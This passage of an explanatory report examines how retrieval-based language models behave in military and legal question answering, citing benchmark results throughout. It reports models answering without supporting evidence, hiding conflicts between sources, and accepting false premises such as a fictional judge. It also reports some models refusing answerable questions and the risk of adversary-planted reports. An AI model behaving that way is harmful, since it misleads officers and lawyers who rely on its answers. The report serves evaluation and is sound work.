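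*SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) introduced a larger test, with 973 multiple-choice and 2,638 open questions drawn from public US doctrine and a decade of defense news. On the multiple-choice questions, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 92.2 percent, and an 8-billion-weight model scored 72.0 percent before training on defense text and 86.0 percent after. GPT-5 also screened the questions for quality, which may have favored it. High scores are both good and bad for a restricted system, because they show how much a model can answer without any document.

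A small public test that does involve retrieval comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. In *Talk to the NDAA*, Garrison, Fisher and Berge (2024) asked GPT-4 and a small model, Mistral-7b, eight questions about a draft of the annual US defense authorization act. The prompt told the models to use the retrieved text and not prior knowledge. The researchers tried four passage lengths and between two and seven passages, so each model answered each question 24 times, and GPT-4 graded all the answers. Mistral's answers were faithful to the retrieved text 89 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for GPT-4's. But GPT-4's answers addressed the question 73 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for Mistral's.

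Both models did poorly on questions about subjects the act did not cover. For example, the act does not mention artificial intelligence in the Coast Guard, but in some answers GPT-4 tried to connect the Coast Guard with passages about AI elsewhere in the act. Another question asked which recruiting study should be the top priority for a federally funded research center. In one run GPT-4 replied that it couldn't say because the text did not rank the studies. This was correct, but the reply failed on both measures, apparently because it didn't name a study. Tuning a system to raise these scores could therefore teach it to stop saying when the text lacks an answer.

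The test of Didact is newer and closer to a working military system. Its 50 questions come from a benchmark of about 6,500 items generated from defense documents and described in *Domain-oriented RAG Assessment (DoRA)* (Doan, Joshi and colleagues, 2026). Didact ranked the right document first for 68 percent of the questions and in the top two for 76 percent. In most of the 16 cases where the wrong document came first, it was a neighboring document in the same series, which is the near-duplicate problem again. The retrieved passages still covered about 90 percent of the reference answers, according to the language model that graded them. Every question had an answer in the collection, so the test could not show how Didact behaves when the answer is missing.

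The Dutch navy team planned a fuller evaluation, but found representative test data hard to gather and relied on feedback sessions with users. As of early December 2026, no public test appears to have measured how often a military retrieval system answers a question when its collection doesn't contain the answer. The underlying problem is how to limit hallucination when a model works from Air Force datasets and then verify the output, which Air Force units list as an open research question in Air University's *Trustworthy Integration of Large Language Models*. The evidence on missing passages therefore comes from general and legal tests.

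### When the passages fall short

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides a way to separate the retriever's failures from the model's. The paper calls context sufficient if the retrieved passages contain enough information to support a plausible answer to the question. For the question "What country does Ali live in?", the passage "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If another passage mentions that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, the context is sufficient.

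Context can be sufficient for an answer that isn't true. The January report alone is sufficient context for the statement that Building 14 is a headquarters. Adding the March report arguably makes the context insufficient, because Joren and colleagues count contradictory information as a gap. A check for sufficient context would pass the January report alone, which is the worse set of documents, so it can't replace finding the newer report.

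Models often answer even when the context is insufficient. Joren and colleagues found that supplying documents made 2024 models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84 percent of questions without documents and 52 percent with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100 percent to under 19 percent. Some of the new answers were correct, since the documents helped on many questions, but when the context was insufficient the models tended to answer wrongly more often than they abstained.

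Smaller open models also show this weakness in tests. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, told 12 models to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. On 300 questions with insufficient passages, each model still answered between 40.0 and 99.3 percent of them. Microsoft's Phi-4 answered the fewest, but it also refused 18 percent of the questions whose passages were sufficient.

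In two other tests, models almost always declined to answer when the passages were plainly off topic. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), the refusal rate was 95 percent with randomly chosen passages. In *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a model that could answer most of the test questions from its training abstained in all 147 runs with true but irrelevant passages. A test that uses random passages will therefore overstate how reliably a system declines when its real searches return related passages that lack the answer.

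Simple relevance checks are also poor at detecting when a passage is on topic but lacks the answer. Chen and colleagues scored each question by the share of its words that appear in the passage. This score ranked answerable questions above unrelated ones in 99.3 percent of pairs. When people had written the unanswerable questions about the same passage, it ranked the answerable question higher in only 57.3 percent of pairs, where guessing would give 50.

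To keep clutter out of the prompt, EngineTalk discards passages below a minimum relevance score, and also any passage that scores less than half the best score. But if a system applied the second rule to the combined scores in the table above, it would drop the March report, at 0.46, and both manuals, leaving the model with only the January report. The same rule would keep all four passages if applied to the vector scores, so the result depends heavily on how a builder scales the numbers.

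A separate checker can test whether the passages are sufficient to answer the question before the model writes anything. Chen and colleagues built one that combines three tests: whether the passages address every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model judges the passages sufficient when it reads them together. Given one sufficient and one insufficient set of passages, it ranked the sufficient set higher 84 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for a frontier model asked directly. The checker runs in under 40 milliseconds on one graphics processor.

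### When the right legal authority is missing

A staff officer who asks which paragraph permits an action is doing something close to legal research, and there is a large legal test of what happens when no such paragraph exists. US judges often follow a citation with a short note of the cited case's holding, or what that court decided. The CaseHOLD test removes the note and offers five candidate holdings. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) added a sixth option, that none of them applies, and in 1,670 of the 5,314 items replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, which made the sixth option right.

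The six text-writing models chose one of the five holdings in 38 to 86 percent of the items that had no correct holding. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, and OpenAI's recent GPT-6 Luna chose a wrong holding 67 percent of the time. Demir also tested four decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text, and they chose wrongly in 30 to 61 percent. The most cautious, TypeSafe's Jev, declined 26 percent of the items that did have a correct holding, while every text-writing model declined under 8 percent of them.

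When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if a decision model from Perplexity agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4 to 9.4 percent of a held-out set that mixed items with and without the right holding. But a person would have to review 12.7 percent of the items that did contain it, up from 3.0 percent. A command can decide whether that extra checking is worthwhile, and for a strike on a possible clinic it surely is.

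These rates do not carry over directly to a staff system. Demir used mostly low-cost models at their lowest reasoning settings, and stronger ones may abstain more. The test also listed the correct response as an option, while a retrieval system must report that the collection lacks the answer without being prompted, or with only a general instruction to do so. But Demir chose replacement holdings that resembled the missing ones, and an ordinary search may return passages that are easier to reject.

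### What an empty search proves

Chen and colleagues point out that vector search returns its top passages even when the index doesn't contain the answer. If nobody has ever reported on Building 77, a search for it returns reports on other buildings. A "nothing found" result has to come from a later step, such as applying a minimum score or having the model state that the passages lack the answer.

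Now suppose an officer asks whether Building 77 is a protected medical site and the system correctly answers that it found no such report. The building may still be a clinic. Perhaps nobody has visited it, or the report sits above the officer's clearance. The report might also call it "the aid station on the north road" and rank too low to reach the prompt. How much the empty search should lower the officer's estimate depends on *r*, the chance that the search would have found a report if the building were medical. If *p* is the chance before the search that the building is medical, then afterward:

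$$P(\text{medical}\mid\text{nothing found})=\frac{p\,(1-r)}{p\,(1-r)+(1-p)}$$

If one building in ten is medical and a search would find half of them, the chance that a building is medical falls from 10 percent to about 5 when the search finds nothing. If the search would find nine in ten, the chance falls to about 1 percent. These figures are invented, and a real staff would rarely know *r*, the share of medical buildings the search would find. That share depends on how thoroughly collectors have covered the district as well as on the software, so it could be low even with a perfect retriever.

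The law protects a hospital because of what it is and how people use it, whether or not a document records it. For buildings that normally serve civilians, such as homes and schools, the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to presume civilian use in case of doubt. The United States has signed but not ratified the protocol. A system that calls a building "not protected" because it found no report reverses that presumption and makes a claim that no document in the collection supports.

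Questions about the text of a manual are different, because the manual is finite. A complete reading can settle whether the 2025 edition of *Target Validation* requires two independent sources, and software can feed every page of one manual to a model. A search that returns three passages doesn't cover the whole manual, so if none of them contains the requirement, the officer should treat the question as still open.

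## When a document contradicts what the model learned in training

Even when the search returns the right passage, that passage may contradict what the model learned in training. For example, the 2025 edition of *Target Validation* might set a limit of 14 days when the model learned 90. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict, and also use the term when two retrieved documents contradict each other.

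Military documents are prone to conflict with what a model learned in training because much of their content differs from public text on purpose. Doctrine gives everyday words such as *secure* narrower meanings, and a model may have learned an old edition of a public manual. Intelligence staffs write reports mostly to add to public knowledge or correct it. Suppose newspapers have named the same general as commander of an enemy corps for two years, and a secret report says a deputy took over last week. The general's name appeared many times in the model's training data, but the deputy's name appears only once, in the prompt.

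When a document contradicts what the model learned in training, the model should follow the document, but sometimes what it learned is correct. A scanning error in a manual might change a truck's weight from 15.0 tons to 150, and a model that has learned about trucks could give a more accurate figure than the manual.

### Two early studies that seemed to disagree

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took passages that answered a question and swapped the answer for another name. In one, the United States declared war in 1917 on Taiwan instead of Germany. Asked whom the US fought, the model still answered Germany. They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage, and calculated a memorization ratio:

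$$M=\frac{p_o}{p_o+p_s}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of answers that repeat the original name and *p*ₛ is the share that give the substitute. The ratio was 27 to 30 percent when the model had seen the answer in training and 1.5 percent on test questions whose answers it had not seen. It rose with model size, from under 15 percent to at least 50 percent for the largest model, which had 11 billion weights. Later accounts put the study's result at about 47 percent, but the ratio varied too much for one number to describe it. The ratio also leaves out answers that matched neither name, which were common.

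Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that swapping names made passages too clumsy to be convincing. An edited passage might call London the capital of the USA and then mention the Washington Monument. They instead had ChatGPT write a complete, fluent passage supporting a wrong answer, used a separate model to check that the passage did support it, and dropped questions on which the tested model's own answer was unstable. On questions about people, places and works, ChatGPT then followed the document about 96 percent of the time, GPT-4 about 91 percent and Google's PaLM 2 about 84 percent. With swapped names, the same three models mostly kept their trained answers.

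The quality of the writing therefore seems to explain much of the gap. In support of this, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) found in *Memory vs. Context?* that all 31 models they tested became more likely to give the document's answer when a fluent passage of roughly 100 words replaced a bare false statement. Approved documents are usually fluent and confident, whether or not they are right.

### One document against the model's own answer

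Newer models usually follow a document that contradicts what they learned in training, but how often they do depends on the surrounding conversation. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that earlier researchers had compared three situations without noticing that they differed. In the first, the model is given only a contradicting document. In the second, its own answer is already in the conversation when the document arrives. In the third, the instruction tells it which source to use.

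Jeripity Venkata tested all three with 9,970 calls to five models. The questions came from a set of 450 about facts such as who directed a film. The "document" was a single sentence that confidently stated a wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the false sentence. The last two columns come from 100 of the questions.

| Model | Document alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
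|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 100 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 100 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 100 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 100 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 100 | 50.6 |

In the second column of figures, the model answered the question in one turn and received the contradicting sentence in the next, with a note that a new source disagreed. DeepSeek's figure is low partly because it gave neither answer about a quarter of the time. Telling GPT-5.5 its earlier answer in the same message as the document left its rate at 98.2 percent. The rate dropped only when the answer appeared as its own turn in the conversation.

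This can happen by accident in staff work. An officer might ask a general question about target validation, get an answer based on the model's training, and only then attach the manual. If the system searches the collection before the model's first reply, the model has no earlier answer to stick to.

Models resisted correction more on well-known facts. Jeripity Venkata sorted the questions by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. After committing to an answer, GPT-5.5 changed it on 94.6 percent of questions in the most obscure third and 71.0 percent in the best-known third. Claude's rates were almost the same, and Llama's fell from 84.6 to 53.8 percent. A model will therefore probably show little resistance to a secret report about an unknown battalion commander, and more to one that contradicts a widely reported fact about a head of state.

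The instruction had the largest effect. When the prompt opened with "Based ONLY on the following document" and banned prior knowledge, every model followed the false sentence almost every time, even when the fact it contradicted was famous. The grounding instruction that Canedo tested also makes models more likely to follow the document. With the opposite instruction, the three commercial models followed the false sentence 6 to 12 percent of the time, but the two models with downloadable weights still followed it in at least half of their answers. A force that runs a downloadable model on its own secure network may find it harder to make the model question a document.

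These figures overstate how often a document overrides something the model knows. Without any document, the five models answered only 40 to 62 percent of the questions correctly, so in many cases the false sentence replaced a wrong guess. This made little difference for Claude, which in the single-message version of the test followed the false sentence on 93 percent of the questions it had answered correctly and 95 percent of the others. The one-sentence documents in the test are also much simpler than a page of a manual.

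Small changes in a prompt's wording can matter as much as the facts involved. Fouilhé and colleagues gave models a false statement about a country's capital and then asked for the capital in several ways, for example as a plain question or with the opening "Of course, the capital of Poland is". Changing only the phrasing shifted how often Qwen3-14B gave the answer it had learned in training by 95 percentage points. Larger models also tended to rely more on what they had learned in training. The further training that turns a raw model into an assistant lowered that reliance by about 13 points on average in the Qwen3 family but raised it by about 21 in one version of Mistral's Ministral-3. A test of one model with one prompt is therefore weak evidence of how its successor will behave.

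Facts that change may be the hardest to correct. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) reports that documents changed models' answers less often for facts that change regularly than for facts that never change. This is a problem for a military staff, because new documents most often correct facts that change, such as who holds a command or what the current edition of a manual contains. Jeripity Venkata looked for a similar effect using the number of edits to each subject's Wikidata entry, and found none after accounting for the subject's fame. However, those questions were mostly about films and books, whose directors and authors do not change.

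Augenstein also warns that artificial tests exaggerate the problem, because real retrieved text rarely contradicted what models had learned in training. That text concerned public claims, and public documents tend to agree with models trained on public documents. A collection of secret reports probably contains more conflicts, though no public study has counted them.

### Why engineers can't just switch off the memory

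If the weights and the document compete to determine a model's answer, an engineer might hope to suppress the weights' influence. Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, components that carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Earlier researchers described some of these as context heads, which bring an answer forward from the prompt, and others as memory heads, which help bring out an answer stored in the weights. If that description is right, turning down the memory heads would make the model rely on its documents.

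Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the most influential attention heads contribute to both the document's answer and the answer learned in training, so turning one down to suppress the trained answer can also weaken the model's use of the document. Fouilhé and colleagues, reviewing that work, add that heads can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly, and that the effect of adjusting several heads together is not the sum of their separate effects. An adjustment that works in tests on capital cities may therefore fail on questions about artillery ranges.

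Fouilhé and colleagues also decoded the models' intermediate layers to see which answer ranked higher at each stage. The trained answer and the document's answer separated clearly only in the second half of the layers, so engineers have no early point where the choice of source is settled and they could reliably intervene.

### When two retrieved documents disagree

Building 14 raises a different problem because the January report conflicts with the March report, and no model learned anything about the building in training.

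Most experiments on conflicting documents use subjects the models already know, and when the documents are evenly split, the models tend to keep their trained answer. When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4 one passage supporting its trained answer and one contradicting it, it kept that answer 65 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent when it saw only contradicting passages. GPT-4 kept its answer 50 percent of the time when two passages contradicted it and one agreed, and 91 percent when two agreed and one contradicted it. *Tug-of-War between Knowledge* (2024) also found that models favor the answer most passages support and prefer evidence that matches what they learned in training.

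Counting the passages that support a claim is a poor way to judge it. If four daily summaries repeat the January report, the retriever may return five passages that call Building 14 a headquarters and one that calls it a clinic, although the five share one source. Analysts call this circular reporting. Software can catch some of it by grouping passages that share an origin, but only if the collection records where each report came from.

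The order of the passages can also change the answer. PaLM 2 kept its trained answer 39 percent of the time when the supporting passage came first and 72 percent when the contradicting passage came first, so it favored the last passage. ChatGPT slightly favored the first passage, and GPT-4 barely changed. Retrieval software usually orders passages by relevance score, not by which report is newer or better sourced.

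All of these models date from 2023, but newer ones still tend to pick one side without mentioning the other. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), researchers hid two contradictory answers in a longer text. When the text was about 1,000 words long, nearly every reply gave only one of the answers. The prompt had asked for a full name only, which discourages explanation. When the researchers removed that request in some of the tests, the models mentioned more of the contradictions but still missed a large majority. A system built to give busy staff short answers has the same weakness.

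The best way to answer depends on why the documents disagree. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) sorts these conflicts by type. If a fact has changed over time, such as the number of people who have visited the International Space Station, the model should prefer recent sources. If the sources contain different opinions, it should present the range of views neutrally. Prompting models to reason about the type of conflict before answering substantially improved their answers.

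It is unclear why the reports on Building 14 conflict. The headquarters may have moved out and a clinic moved in, which would make the newer report right. If one of the collectors made a mistake instead, the better-graded January report is more likely to be right. A model that assumes one explanation and answers accordingly would hide the question the officer most needs to settle.

### Showing the conflict to the user

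A model can also help by reporting the conflict and leaving the decision to the reader, but models often don't. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) selected 86 questions in health, psychology and economics that all five of their models reliably answered correctly. For each question, another model wrote a realistic document arguing for a wrong answer. In a multiple-choice test that also used two older sets of conflicts, only about a third of the replies mentioned that the document contradicted what the model knew. GPT-5.4 mentioned it most often.

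When Luo and colleagues put the false documents into realistic writing tasks, the models flagged almost all of the least plausible ones but only about a quarter of the most plausible. An officer will probably notice that a truck does not weigh 150 tons, but both the officer and the model could easily miss a weight of 16.5 tons given in place of 15.0.

Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two downloadable models, from Qwen and DeepSeek, flagged the conflict much more often in their written reasoning than in their answers. Many chat interfaces hide that reasoning, so a military system could usefully scan it for signs of a conflict and show them to the user. This would miss some conflicts, since Claude Sonnet 5 flagged them more often in its answers than in its reasoning. Luo and colleagues gave the models no standing instruction, and one that asks them to report disagreements might raise these rates.

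Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, compared prompts for Gemini 2.5 Flash on 2,250 altered passages. With an ordinary retrieval prompt, the model answered 63.0 percent of the questions correctly. Telling the model to use the passage but override it when it contradicted established facts raised accuracy to 73.5 percent. Accuracy reached 78.1 percent when the model wrote out the document's answer, its own answer and the disputed premise before deciding.

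The longer procedure helped with swapped names and logical contradictions. It made no clear difference when the researchers had altered a date or period, scoring 71.3 percent against 68.8 percent for the ordinary prompt. A staff would most want an improvement here, because errors of time are among the most likely in a collection that holds old manuals and aging reports.

Chen and colleagues then inserted mistakes into the written steps, or cut the steps short, to check whether they controlled the answer. These changes strongly affected the final answer in Gemini but not in the Claude models they tested. The orderly comparison of two sources that an officer reads may therefore have had little to do with how the model chose between them.

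A builder can also train extra components to detect conflicts. *Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a model signals for whether the passage is on topic, whether it is factually consistent, and whether the model could answer unaided. On small models, this cut the rate at which misleading passages overrode correct knowledge by 29 percentage points compared with prompting. On another team's test, however, the method scored 17.0, while a plain model without it scored 27.5.

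### Obedience and error

The test in *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) shows why no fixed policy toward documents works everywhere. Pham Van and Tran gave models the same question with a correct set of facts, a set missing the key fact, a set containing a wrong answer, or a set containing both the right and wrong answers. A correct reply earned a point, a wrong one lost a point, and declining to answer scored zero. They then multiplied the average by 100.

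Let π be the share of documents that are right. A method that always treats documents the same way then has the expected score

$$S(\pi)=\pi\,S_{\text{right}}+(1-\pi)\,S_{\text{wrong}}$$

which is a straight line between its score on right documents and its score on wrong ones. With Qwen3.5 as the model, methods that follow the documents scored between 64 and 72 on right ones and between −57 and −74 on wrong ones. Take a method with scores of 70 and −65. If 95 percent of the documents are right, it averages about 63. If 60 percent are right, it averages 16, and below 48 percent it does harm. None of the 13 existing methods that Pham Van and Tran tested did well on both right and wrong documents.

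Making a model follow its documents more closely can lead to more wrong answers when a document is wrong. Contrastive decoding, one technique for doing this, calculates the probabilities of the next word with and without the document, then boosts the words that the document made more likely. A version called AdaCAD applies a stronger boost when the two sets of probabilities differ more. On Llama 3.1 8B, AdaCAD had the best score of any method when the documents were right, 66.8 against 55.7 for the plain model. When the document was wrong and the model knew the right answer, AdaCAD answered wrongly 70 percent of the time. The plain model did so 20 percent of the time and usually declined to answer.

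AdaCAD fails because the size of a disagreement between a document and the model does not show which one is wrong. When the documents were wrong, its average boost was practically the same whether the model's own answer was right (0.375) or not (0.367).

Pham Van and Tran propose keeping both answers and adding an estimate, π, of how reliable the documents are. The model first writes down what it knows, and a small trained component rates how likely each note is to be true. The reply then states what the documents support and what the model recalls, and a final step uses π, which the user sets, to choose one answer or decline. When Pham Van and Tran set π to the true share of correct documents, their method beat the best existing one at every mixture of right and wrong documents, by up to 26 points, but a military staff would have to guess π.

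A single value of π would not suit a military collection. For a question about what Army doctrine requires, the current manual is right by definition, so π is close to 1 and the model should follow the manual even when it contradicts what the model learned in training. For a C3 report, which is only possibly true, π is much lower. Analysts' existing grades could supply a rough starting value for each document, though nobody has published a test of this.

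The point at which a system should commit to an answer also depends on the cost of error. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs *c* and declining is worth nothing, then answering pays only when the probability *q* of being right satisfies

$$q>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

Pham Van and Tran set *c*, the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a correct one, to 1, so their system answers when it is more than 50 percent sure. If wrongly calling a clinic a headquarters does 99 times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the system should answer only if it is more than 99 percent sure. Neither report on Building 14 justifies confidence close to that level.

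For a vetted collection, strict obedience to the documents is still usually the better default. In the same test, Qwen3.5 without documents was right about as often as it was wrong, so following documents is better than ignoring them as long as roughly half or more are right. A model that follows documents strictly also repeats any errors left in them, whether they come from a typist, an old edition or an adversary who planted a false report. Instructing the model to check documents against its own knowledge would catch some of these errors, but it would also bring back the knowledge from training that the collection was meant to keep out.

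For most intelligence questions, even that check is unavailable. The gains Pham Van and Tran reported disappeared on questions where the model lacked the knowledge. If the March report had the wrong building number, no model could tell from its training, and one that followed its documents perfectly would report a clinic at Building 14 and cite the report correctly.

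## Error rates of legal research tools that search closed collections

Most of the experiments so far test one step in isolation, such as the search or the model's choice between a retrieved document and what it learned in training. In a finished product all the steps run together, and an error in any of them can reach the answer. The best public measurements of such products come from law, where publishers have sold them since 2023 and an expert can usually determine whether an answer is right.

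Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three legal research tools in the spring of 2024. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI searches the company's library of cases, statutes, regulations and commentary. Thomson Reuters sells the other two on its Westlaw platform. AI-Assisted Research searches Westlaw's cases and statutes, and Ask Practical Law AI searches only guidance written by the company's lawyers. For comparison, the researchers put the same questions to GPT-4 without giving it any documents.

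### Scoring 202 questions by hand

The researchers publicly registered their 202 questions before the test, so they could not later pick only the ones that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam courses. The answers to 70 depended on place or time, as when federal appeals courts disagree. Thirty were about a simple fact, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. One of these asked for a case showing that a pedestrian commits theft by absorbing sunlight that would have fallen on someone's solar panels.

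People with legal expertise then scored every answer. An answer counted as a hallucination if it was incorrect, meaning it contained any false information, or misgrounded, meaning it cited a source that did not support it or did not apply. It counted as accurate if it was correct and had valid sources, and as incomplete if it was a refusal or a correct answer without citations. Another person rescored 48 answers without seeing the first scores and agreed on 85 percent of them.

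| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 175 words |

GPT-4 hallucinated more often than all three products, so searching a collection helped. The comparison probably overstates their advantage slightly, because the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, and a model that hedges less makes more claims that can be wrong.

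Ask Practical Law AI searched the narrowest collection but hallucinated as often as Lexis+ AI over the whole test. It often had no suitable document, and it gave incomplete answers to 62 percent of the questions. When incomplete answers are excluded, nearly half of its answers contained a hallucination, compared with 44 percent for Westlaw and about a fifth for Lexis+ AI. Magesh and colleagues suggest that Westlaw's long answers contributed to its rate, since they contain more statements that can be false.

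The researchers made the questions hard on purpose to test the vendors' claim that retrieval had solved the problem. They do not present 17 to 33 percent as the error rate in everyday practice.

### Judge Wilgarten and the overruled standard

Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It listed *Luther v. Locke*, a real case from 2010, with a working citation. The search had probably matched the name, since the plaintiff was William Luther and the court's order uses the word "judge" nine times in about 900 words. Judge Brinkema wrote the order, which was unpublished and had been cited only once outside the case's own history. The answer repeated the user's false premise by attributing the order to Wilgarten, although its next sentence described an appeal from a decision by a Judge Ellis.

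In the second failure, Lexis+ AI presented a real but overruled standard as current law. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, the US Supreme Court held that states may not place an "undue burden" on abortion before a fetus is viable. The Court overruled *Casey* in 2022, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. Lexis+ AI cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which describes *Casey* and which no court has overturned. LexisNexis marks cases to show how later courts have treated them, and the mark beside *Reynolds* was positive.

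That mark was correct for *Reynolds*, but it did not cover the older rule that the document describes. Deleting *Casey* from the collection would not have helped, because later cases repeat its holding. This query is not in the table because the researchers ran it as a trial before they registered the 202 questions. Ask Practical Law AI made the same mistake in the test itself. It cited three articles that all discuss the reversal, including one whose title mentions the overturning of *Roe v. Wade*.

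Westlaw's handling of overruled cases could make such errors harder to detect. Several times, the researchers saw it state a rule from an overruled case without citing any source. They suspect that the software adds citations after the model has written the text and omits citations to cases with a red warning flag. If so, the lawyer gets the outdated rule without the link that would have shown the warning.

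### Where the errors came from

Each product lists the documents it retrieved. Magesh and colleagues compared this list with the answer and inferred what had contributed to each hallucination. One hallucination can have several causes, so the columns do not add up to 100 percent.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
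| The source did not apply: wrong court, date or statute, or overruled | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model reasoned wrongly from its sources | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Lexis+ AI's most common failure was in searching for sources. For example, when asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts, it relied on a source that defines moral turpitude, an unrelated term that sounds similar.

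Westlaw often found useful documents but misread them. In a dispute over the online game *Second Life*, the court mentioned that the game's owner had announced it would recognize players' intellectual property. Westlaw's answer presented this announcement as the court's ruling. For another case, *Robers v. United States*, it gave the opposite of the Supreme Court's decision. A better search would not have prevented either error. These percentages are estimates, because the researchers could not see which passages of a document had reached the model.

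### The vendors' replies and newer tests

Jeff Pfeifer, LexisNexis's chief product officer for North America and the UK, responded in *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*, an article in Law360, which LexisNexis owns. He said that the company's own data suggested a much lower rate and that users can check the linked citations. LexisNexis later explained that it had promised only that "all linked legal citations are hallucination-free", meaning that the links lead to real documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could meet that standard by citing *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school desegregation case, in reply to every question.

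Thomson Reuters objected that the first version of the study had used Ask Practical Law AI for research into primary law, which was not its purpose, and said that Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was the right tool. The company had refused the researchers' three earlier requests for access to that product. It then granted access, and AI-Assisted Research hallucinated about twice as often as the other two tools in the study.

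A stronger objection is the study's age. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the study predates both Lexis's Protégé and the August 2025 release of Westlaw's CoCounsel, and advises reading it with caution. It also quotes a commentator who complains that the vendors have pointed to internal data without publishing it.

A newer independent study from Stanford also found frequent errors in the two publishers' tools, though it measured something different. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested the features that both companies sell for comparing state laws on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the US states. The answers were checked against tables that Department of Labor attorneys had compiled. Westlaw's tool was right 58 percent of the time and Lexis+ AI 64 percent, while answering "yes" to everything would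 have scored 50 percent.

Westlaw wrongly answered "yes" 596 times, often by citing provisions on a related subject. Lexis+ AI rarely made this error, but it found only 29 percent of the provisions that existed. Its answers also depended on how many states the user selected, and 12 of 24 changed when the question covered three states at a time instead of all fifty.

The team's own tool, STARA, processes whole statutes with their definitions and cross-references, and it scored 83 percent. When the researchers checked its 181 apparent false positives, 135 were real provisions that the government attorneys had missed, which raised the score to 92 percent. The researchers did not recheck the commercial tools in full. In a sample of 47 apparent false positives from Westlaw, only 5 were right, so correcting its score would have raised it little. Westlaw's 300-character limit on questions had forced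 the researchers to shorten the background they supplied, which may have lowered its score.

The omissions matter because a reader can't see them. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, distinguishes errors in an answer, which a reviewer can check against the record, from missing authorities, which a reviewer can find only by redoing the research. Hallucination rates mostly exclude missing authorities. Magesh and colleagues, for example, counted an answer to only part of a question as correct if everything in it was true.

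The most favorable recent result comes from Vals AI's *VLAIR*, a test of 200 US legal questions in July 2025. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Three specialist tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, scored between 78 and 81 percent for accuracy. ChatGPT, which could search the open web, scored 80 percent. On a combined score for accuracy, sourcing and presentation, the four tools scored between 74 and 78 percent, while a group of lawyers who worked without generative AI scored 69 percent.

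In this test, restricting the collection did not make the specialist tools' answers more accurate than ChatGPT's, but it did raise their scores for source quality six points above ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT could not find a judgment, it often said so but still answered from its training data, which sometimes earned partial credit. A military force that wants answers drawn only from approved documents would count such answers as failures.

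Vals has a commercial relationship with at least one participant, and it let vendors withdraw before publication. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that the market leaders were absent. The scores therefore cover companies that were willing to have them published.

### From single claims to whole answers

A score for a whole answer does not show how many bad sentences it contains. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, counted both bad answers and bad sentences. They used ClaimRAG-LAW, a benchmark of 317 questions with expert-validated answers. It has 149 questions in English on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and 168 in French on Luxembourg's civil code. They tested eight systems, pairing each of two retrievers, the keyword formula BM25 and an embedding model called E5, with each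 of four language models.

The evaluation splits each answer into minimal factual claims and labels each claim as supported, contradicted or neither. Only supported claims pass. This table gives the claim-level rate, which is the percentage of claims that fail, and the answer-level rate, which is the percentage of answers with at least one failed claim.

| System | Claims per answer, GDPR | Claim-level rate, GDPR | Answer-level rate, GDPR | Answer-level rate, civil code |
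|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.5 | 20.1 | 8.3 |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 13.5 | 2.9 | 30.9 | 15.5 |
| BM25 + Mixtral 8x7B | 10.1 | 3.4 | 20.1 | 41.1 |
| BM25 + Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6 | 4.6 | 29.5 | 45.8 |
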